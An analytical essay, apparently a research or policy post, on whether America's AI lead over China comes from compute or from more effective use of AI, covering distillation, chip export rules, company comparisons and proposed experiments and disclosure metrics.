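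The last row looks extreme, but recent progress gives a reason to consider it. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index has grown about 90% faster since April 2024 than before. The eight-month doubling time for algorithms comes from models up to 2023, before this speedup. If capability still rises by the same amount for each tenfold increase in effective compute, then the logarithm of effective compute must also be growing 90% faster, which turns 12-fold annual growth into about 110-fold. A tenfold gap in compute would then predict a lag of about six months, leaving nothing to explain by distillation or better use.

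Evidence on distillation makes growth that fast unlikely. If distillation makes up for a factor of about three in compute, as Epoch AI's estimate of several-fold savings suggests, and the lag is six and a half months, the growth rate is about ninefold a year. That reasoning is somewhat circular, because the distillation estimates rest on thin data. But Chinese developers say the new defences against distillation are hurting them, which suggests distillation had helped them. The index may also have sped up partly because reasoning models brought a large gain that followers copied within months, which makes the frontier move faster without making a shortage of chips matter less.

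Astral Codex Ten equates a tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years, which implies growth of only three- to tenfold a year. The slow end of that range is hard to reconcile with the growth in training compute alone.

Changing the compute ratio has a smaller effect. At 12-fold growth, the predicted lag is about nine months with the lowest ratio, 6, and 13 months with the highest, 16. An error of 50% in the number of Chinese chips therefore changes the prediction by only about two months.

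The formula also leaves out the delay between buying chips and releasing a model trained on them. Models released in late 2026 depend mostly on the chips developers had by early 2026. This year's rise in the American share of new compute should therefore affect the gap more in 2027 than it has so far.

### Companies with more chips and weaker models

If compute decided the lead between companies as well as countries, the companies with the most compute would have the best models. The Epoch Capabilities Index allows a partial test, because Epoch AI lists estimated training compute for some of the models.

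| Model | Developer | Released | Training compute (trillion trillion operations) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 4.0 | 139.3 |
| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 350 | 138.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | February 2025 | 33 | 141.6 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 500 | 147.4 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | Alibaba | July 2025 | 4.8 | 145.3 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 66 | 150.0 |
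| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot | November 2025 | 4.2 | 145.1 |

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which is now part of SpaceX, used almost 90 times as much compute on Grok 3 as DeepSeek used on R1, and got a slightly lower score. Much of the explanation is that R1 was a reasoning model and the tested version of Grok 3 was not. That excuse does not apply to Grok 4. It used about 7.6 times as much compute as GPT-5, which by the formula should have put it almost ten months ahead at 12-fold growth. It scored lower instead, and GPT-5 came out only a month later.

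Epoch AI labels the compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative, and training is only part of what a developer uses compute for. OpenAI may have used more compute on experiments and found a way to train with less. Even so, the difference in efficiency between the two American companies was about as large as the difference in compute between the United States and China.

xAI had an unusual amount of compute under its own control. It was the only major independent developer that owned most of the chips it used, according to Epoch AI, while OpenAI and Anthropic rented nearly all of theirs.

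Meta also has many chips but has had limited success. It is one of five companies that together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Its best model ranks above Kimi K3.1 Pro and below Claude Fable 5.2 on the Artificial Analysis index. But Meta's total is a poor measure of the compute behind its frontier models, because Meta uses many of its chips to choose posts and advertisements for its users. A fair comparison would count only the chips its AI researchers can use, and nobody outside Meta knows that number.

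Anthropic had less compute than OpenAI in 2025 (1.4 gigawatts to 1.9), but it has the better model of the two in late 2026. The formula converts OpenAI's compute advantage into a lead of about a month and a half, which a single release can reverse. That lead is too small for the result to support or refute the claim.

The lead among Chinese AI companies has changed repeatedly. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had the top Chinese model on Arena in March 2026. CAISI then called DeepSeek V4 the most capable Chinese model, and Moonshot's Kimi models took the lead in the summer. ByteDance is one of the four companies behind the $102 billion of planned Chinese spending, while DeepSeek's estimated total spending by early 2025 was about $1.6 billion. Epoch AI guesses that ByteDance's Doubao Pro, like Grok 3 and Grok 4, performed poorly for its compute.

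ByteDance is trailing for two reasons specific to the company, neither related to how well its researchers use AI. Its chatbot has about 380 million monthly users, according to 80,000 Hours, and serving them takes up chips of the kind DeepSeek can use for research. ByteDance also decided against distillation.

Zhipu is a better example of a company doing well with little compute. In 2025, it and MiniMax together spent less than a tenth of what Anthropic spent on compute. If Zhipu accounted for half of that, Anthropic had at least 20 times its compute. At 12-fold growth a year, that gap would put Zhipu more than 14 months behind. GLM-5.3 was only six to seven months behind Opus 5.5, so Zhipu must have made up for a factor of about five in compute, well above the 1.6 to 2.9 for China as a whole.

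Compute rank is a poor predictor of model rank among companies whose compute differs by less than about tenfold. It is a better predictor between the United States and China, as no Chinese developer has had the best model on Epoch AI's index since 2023. One reason is that the comparison between countries depends on each country's best company, so the failures of Meta or xAI hurt America little as long as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google succeeds. China also has several strong developers, but all of them work with far fewer chips than the American leaders.

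### More chips, then fewer

The United States both loosened and tightened its chip policy during 2026, which changed how much compute Chinese developers could get. In January the Trump administration announced rules that could have given Chinese companies 890,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips, according to a CNAS estimate cited by TIME. CNAS said that was more than double the number of chips Chinese manufacturers would produce in 2026, which implies a forecast of fewer than 445,000. By IDC's count, Huawei alone shipped 572,000 in six months, so either the forecast was far too low or IDC included many weaker chips that CNAS left out.

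An H200 has the same processing capacity as an H100 but more memory. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies that China had the equivalent of about two million H100s at the end of 2025, so the full 890,000 H200s would have added about 45%. At 12-fold annual growth, that would have cut China's lag by a little under two months. Beijing gave up that gain when it effectively blocked the imports. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the bans on advanced chips and had never been money.

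The Commerce Department's November rule tightened controls on American chips in overseas data centres. Many of these data centres are in Asia outside China and had been renting to Chinese customers for years. Tom's Hardware cites a Bloomberg report that the region now has more capacity than customers, which suggests that Chinese companies had been renting a good deal of it.

The formula predicts that China's lag would grow by about a month and a half if it lost all its rented chips, which make up nearly a quarter of its compute. Losing both the rented and smuggled chips would remove almost half of its compute and add about three months to the lag. These are national averages. A company that trained its models mainly on rented chips would lose much more than a quarter of its compute, while one with its own chips in China would lose little.

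Zhipu appears to be among the companies hit hardest. Reuters attributed the delay to its next flagship model to reduced access to advanced chips and to defences against distillation. The reports appeared within about a week of the new rule taking effect, so the rule is very unlikely to have caused the whole delay. Earlier pressure on data centres, or customers and owners preparing for the rule, may have contributed.

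DeepSeek is trying to reduce its dependence on Nvidia by adapting its software to Huawei's Ascend chips. This should protect it from the rental rules, but the Ascend chips are slower and their programming tools are less mature.

### Whether resource advantages last

Gilad Abiri argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) that AI capabilities spread so fast that even large advantages in resources have not produced lasting gaps. Governments have held back AI rules partly because they fear losing the race, and in his view they are giving up safety for a large lead that is not available.

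Several events of 2026 fit this argument. In July, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which Faster, Please! judged about level with Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June. Kimi K3 also topped a coding ranking. Britain's AI Security Institute found a narrower gap that summer than a year earlier. Meta and xAI had enormous resources but did not gain a lead from them.

No American company keeps a particular ability to itself for long. China will probably have a model as capable as Mythos, which raised serious national security concerns, within months of Mythos's release in the United States. A tenfold advantage in compute gives roughly half a year of exclusive use of a new ability, which is little compared with what the extra compute costs.

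But the lead has lasted. Chinese developers have reached one American milestone after another since 2023, and each time the American developers had already moved on. For a government that wants to be ahead when very capable AI arrives, the lead has to last until then, and it does not matter that a rival soon matches each earlier model.

The short gap also depended on channels that Washington and the American companies are now closing. If distillation halves the American lead, as the Institute for Progress estimates, Chinese developers have kept up partly because American companies let them query American models. Abiri's evidence shows how quickly capabilities spread while those channels were open, and it is too early to know how quickly they will spread as the channels close.

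None of this means that protecting the lead requires looser rules. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has argued that "every month counts" because America is only six to nine months ahead. ChinaTalk replies that a delay would shrink the lead less than it seems. If American companies tested each new model for an extra six months before releasing it, Chinese developers would also wait six months longer for the outputs they learn from.

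## Evidence that would separate compute from effective use

The United States has about ten times China's compute and leads in AI by roughly six to nine months, but American developers may also use AI more effectively. The two advantages have grown together, so it is impossible to tell from the past few years how much each has contributed to the lead.

### Why the two advantages grow together

*A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026), by OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, describes the company's growth as a cycle. Compute makes better models possible, better models attract more users, users bring in revenue, and revenue buys more compute. Friar's figures fit this description closely. The last column divides revenue by compute.

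| Year | OpenAI's compute | Annualised revenue | Revenue per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 gigawatts | $2 billion | $10 billion |
| 2024 | 0.6 gigawatts | $6 billion | $10 billion |
| 2025 | about 1.9 gigawatts | over $20 billion | about $10.5 billion |

Friar believes that more compute would have brought OpenAI customers and revenue sooner. But the same numbers would appear if OpenAI ordered chips to match the sales it expected, and Friar also writes that the company commits money in stages as demand appears. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff numbers at frontier developers grew two- to threefold a year and that algorithms became about three times as efficient each year. Because these grew at a similar pace to compute, compute, talent and skill all explain the results about equally well.

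The cycle can also start before customers pay. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies fund their spending more from outside investment than from revenue. A developer that works unusually well can show a promising model, raise money and buy chips. An outsider who later compares compute with results will see that the leading company has many chips and may conclude that the chips caused its lead.

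Effective use of AI in research is also hard to separate from compute, because AI agents run on chips. The median OpenAI researcher used roughly $150 worth of AI a day in early July 2026 and about $600 by late August, according to a description of OpenAI's chart by Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI. Researchers may have learned to hand over more work, but OpenAI also had enough chips to run the agents. A developer short of chips could not have done the same, however skilled its staff.

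### Effective use as whatever is left over

Effective use has no agreed measure, so people tend to infer it from what compute doesn't explain. Economists estimate productivity this way, as the growth in output that remains after accounting for labour and capital. According to Cunningham and colleagues, AI researchers usually estimate algorithmic progress the same way. With this method, any mistake about compute also makes the estimate of effective use wrong.

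Suppose the leader's overall advantage is fivefold. If it has six times the follower's compute, the follower must be using its chips 1.2 times as well as the leader, and if it has 16 times the compute, 3.2 times as well. Published estimates of the American compute advantage cover that whole range, so the same overall lead could imply that Chinese developers are slightly better or far better at using AI.

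Using the wrong formula causes a similar error. Suppose capability equals training compute times the smaller of compute and algorithm quality, which is Cunningham and colleagues' extreme formula. Two developers both have algorithms of quality 10, but one has 10 units of training compute and the other has 5, so their capabilities are 100 and 25. Dividing capability by compute gives 10 and 5, which makes the larger developer look twice as good at using its chips, although both use identical methods.

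If effective use means whatever part of the lead compute doesn't explain, no result could contradict the claim that the two factors decide the lead. A test needs a separate measure of effective use, which researchers choose before they see the results.

### Five tests

The table sets out what to expect from each test if one factor does most of the work.

| Test | If compute decides the lead | If effective use decides it | What is missing |
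|---|---|---|---|
| A sudden cut in compute | After a training cycle, the lag grows most at companies that lost most chips | The lag hardly changes | How much compute each company rented |
| One open-weight model in several organisations | With equal compute, all gain about the same | Some organisations consistently gain far more | Shared tasks and published results |
| Equal compute, different AI tools and methods | The best method is worth much less than the gap in compute | The best method is worth several times the compute | Trials that change the method as well as the model |
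| Randomised trial inside a developer | Extra AI labour soon stops helping without extra chips | Extra AI labour keeps helping on the same chips | A trial that varies both |
| Several companies over several years | Capability rises after compute does, at a given level of use | Capability rises after use does, at a given level of compute | Research compute and use, by company and year |

### A cut in compute

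The American rule of November 2026 on rented chips offers a natural experiment, but its effect should be clearer in a comparison between companies than in the national average. Losing every rented chip should add only about a month and a half to China's average lag, well within its normal variation. If effective compute at the frontier grows 12-fold a year, a developer that loses half its compute should fall a little over three months further behind, and one that loses three quarters should fall almost seven. The lag of a developer with its own chips in China should barely change.

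Because developers release models some time after getting the chips to train them, the rule's full effect should come in the second half of 2027. The rule is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of any widening in December 2026.

American companies also tightened their defences against distillation that autumn, which could widen the lag by itself. ByteDance would be a clearer test than most, since it has told its staff that it does not distil. If it lost many rented chips and then fell further behind, the loss of compute would be the most likely explanation.

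Developers also reassign compute when a rule restricts some of its uses. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models to more secure research environments because early evidence suggested they might have critical hacking capabilities. Over the following week, the chips assigned to training and experiments with Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The chips assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the decline and implies that the total fell by about 2%.

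A Chinese developer that lost its rented chips might keep training as before by using chips that had been serving customers. Its lag would not grow, and an observer might wrongly conclude that compute did not matter. Researchers therefore need to know how many chips each company lost and how it divides the rest.

### The same model in different organisations

With open-weight models, an experiment could give several organisations exactly the same AI, along with the same compute and research problems. Differences in the results would still reflect both staff talent and skill in using AI, so each organisation would also need teams working without AI for comparison.

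*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for tracking how far AI has taken over AI research. One is suitable here because it compares how people alone, AI alone, and people with AI perform on the same tasks. Suppose one laboratory solves 10 problems without AI and 20 with it, while another solves 20 without and 30 with. The second laboratory has better researchers and solves more problems in both cases, but the first uses AI better, since AI doubled its output and raised the second's by only half.

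Chan and colleagues warn that results depend heavily on the software around a model, which makes benchmark scores hard to compare. That sensitivity is useful for this test because building good software around a model is part of using it well. Performance differences between the AI-only teams would show how much each organisation's software adds.

Thousands of organisations already run the same Chinese models, but they choose their own tasks and seldom publish what they gained. An open-weight model used for a test would also be some months behind the frontier. If newer models need less guidance, the test would overstate how much an organisation's skill matters with the best ones.

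### Equal chips, different methods

TasteVal gave every model much the same tools, so its results mainly show how much a better model helps. To measure the effect of use, researchers would also have to vary how people work with the model. One way is to give four groups of teams equal compute, with two groups using an older model and two using a newer one. For each model, one group would work by an ordinary method and the other by the best method known.

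The most useful result would show how much extra compute a team using the ordinary method needs to match a team using the best one, because it would measure method and chips in the same unit. At 12-fold yearly growth, a tenfold gap in compute should produce an 11-month lead. If the best method were worth 1.5 times the compute, it would offset about two of those months. A follower could close the whole gap only with a method worth ten times the compute, and only if the leader did not adopt it too.

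Anthropic already has a task that would suit this test. It asks each new Claude model to speed up the same code for training a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. For the test, Anthropic could give one of these models to several teams that work in different ways.

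A method that works best on a small problem may do little at the frontier. Anthropic asked a group of Claude agents to find ways for a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. The agents recovered 97% of the performance that weak supervision loses, while two human researchers recovered 23% in about a week. But the agents' result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

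### Randomised trials inside a developer

A frontier developer could randomly assign compute and AI labour to its research teams, varying the two separately, so that the feedback loop could not explain differences between the teams. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, suggest randomising researchers' compute budgets. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomising both research labour and experiment compute, and using AI labour in place of human labour to make the experiment less expensive. A developer could also take the cheaper approach of asking its managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

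Such a trial could also estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution, if the differences between teams are large. The table applies the research-effort formula, with equal weights on compute and labour, to teams that get more AI labour but no extra chips.

| σ | Twice the AI labour | Ten times the AI labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 1.46 | 4.3 |

With twice the labour, the highest and lowest results differ by less than 10%, which is hard to measure in research output and which managers could hardly estimate. With ten times the labour, they differ by a factor of more than two. A company could not hire ten times as many researchers for a trial, but it could run ten times as many agents, so an experiment with agents would be both cheaper and more informative. The developer would have to count the chips that run agents separately from those that run experiments,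 or it would increase labour and experimental compute at once.

A doubling trial would still help show how much each input contributes at today's mix of inputs. Ho and Whitfill estimate from company spending that compute accounts for about two thirds of research effort. If σ is 1, that share cuts their estimates of the return on software research to a third of their original values, and all of them fall below the level at which AI progress could accelerate without extra chips. The trial would therefore also help show whether a lead in using AI for research can reinforce itself.

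METR had trouble finding programmers willing to work without AI, but a developer could avoid this problem by giving some teams ordinary access to AI and others ten times as much. But teams in one company share code and ideas, so discoveries by the teams with more access would help the others and make the difference look smaller. Some methods can also be shown to work only in very large training runs. Ho and Whitfill point out that testing those methods takes enough compute for a frontier training run, which few organisations have.

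### Many companies over several years

Whitfill and Wu have assembled yearly data on four developers, but much of it is guesswork. Their headcounts do not separate researchers from other staff. Their pay figures come partly from company accounts and partly from job advertisements and salary websites. Where a company released no major model in a year, they assumed it used as much training compute as the year before. They also assumed that AI did no research work before 2025, so their data cannot show whether some companies used AI better.

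A better panel would record research compute, research use and capability separately for each company. Researchers would compare each company with its own past, to remove the effect of lasting differences such as good management, and check which changes came first. Because success attracts investment, they would also need changes in compute that the company did not choose, such as a late delivery of chips. Ten developers reporting every quarter would produce 40 observations a year, compared with Whitfill and Wu's 27 for a whole decade. The panel would still need several years of data, and the race might end first if timelines are short.

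### What developers could report now

Five of the metrics in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* would do most to fill the panel. The ratings are those of Chan and colleagues.

| Metric | Ease of collecting it | Commercial sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Compute's share of research spending | High | Moderate |
| Compute by activity (training, experiments, AI agents, customers) | Moderate to high | High |
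| Number of researchers, and how widely their performance varies | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
| How researchers divide their time | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Yearly fall in the compute needed for a given score | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |

Compute's share of research spending is the cost of compute for research divided by all research spending, including pay. A company that spends $6 billion on research compute and $1 billion on everything else has a share of 86%. Companies could calculate this share from accounts they already keep. It should rise as AI takes over work from people, but it also rises if a company starts a larger training run, pays more for chips or wastes them. Chan and colleagues suggest reading it with the breakdown of compute by activity, which would show whether the extra money went to AI agents or to training.

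The first four metrics measure how much a company uses AI but give little indication of how well it does so. Two developers could devote the same share of compute to agents and get very different results. The yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given score comes closer to measuring results, but it could be due to better data, a borrowed idea or skilful use of AI. The spread of performance among researchers may be the best clue, because Chan and colleagues expect it to widen if some people get much more out of AI tools than others.

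OpenAI and Anthropic could report most of this now. OpenAI has published how it allocates some of its training chips among classes of model, and it sorts its agents' work into categories that Epoch AI developed, which other companies could adopt. Anthropic has published the share of its new code that Claude writes, more than 80% in May 2026, and Claude's success rate on tasks of varying difficulty. For some other companies, outsiders can estimate this from public filings, and Epoch AI has estimated how MiniMax and Zhipu divide their research compute.

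American law requires companies to disclose almost none of this evidence. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, explain that the government used emergency powers in January 2024 to collect information privately from frontier developers. It proposed a permanent reporting rule that September but never finalised it. They want companies to voluntarily publish how they divide their compute and what drives their progress, and think the public interest in these figures outweighs the commercial risk. Chan and colleagues are more cautious about compute figures because they reveal a company's resources to its competitors. They suggest that governments collect these figures in confidence, perhaps as industry-wide totals.

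Combined totals would be useless for these tests because they hide the differences between companies. An outside evaluator that saw several companies' figures, as METR saw Anthropic's, could compare the companies without publishing the raw numbers.

### What would refute the claim

The clearest evidence that neither compute nor effective use decides the lead would be a gap between two rivals that are equal in both. The gap would have to last through several model releases, since one good release can put either company ahead for a month or two. If one developer stayed six months ahead for two years, and independent measures showed no difference in chips or use, then something else, such as talent or ideas, must be deciding the lead.

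If a group of researchers left the leader for a rival with the same chips and AI tools, and the rival then took the lead and kept it, that would be strong evidence that talent caused the lead, especially if it happened more than once.

If a developer with less compute than a rival, and no better use of AI, passed that rival and stayed ahead, that would count against the claim that compute decides the lead. So would a large cut in compute that left a developer's lag unchanged for a full training cycle, if its measured use of AI had not improved and it had not shifted chips from customers to research.

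Grok 4 scored lower than GPT-5 despite using much more training compute, which is evidence against the idea that training compute alone decides the lead. It would refute the claim that compute and effective use together decide the lead only if xAI had at least as much total compute as OpenAI and used AI at least as effectively, and nobody has measured how effectively the two companies use AI.

Distillation already contradicts the strictest version of the claim that compute or effective use decides the lead, because it puts followers several months ahead of where their own chips and skill with AI would. Defenders of the claim can limit it to rivals that do not train on each other's outputs, but they would have to do so before the results come in and accept that the narrower claim does not yet describe the race between the United States and China.
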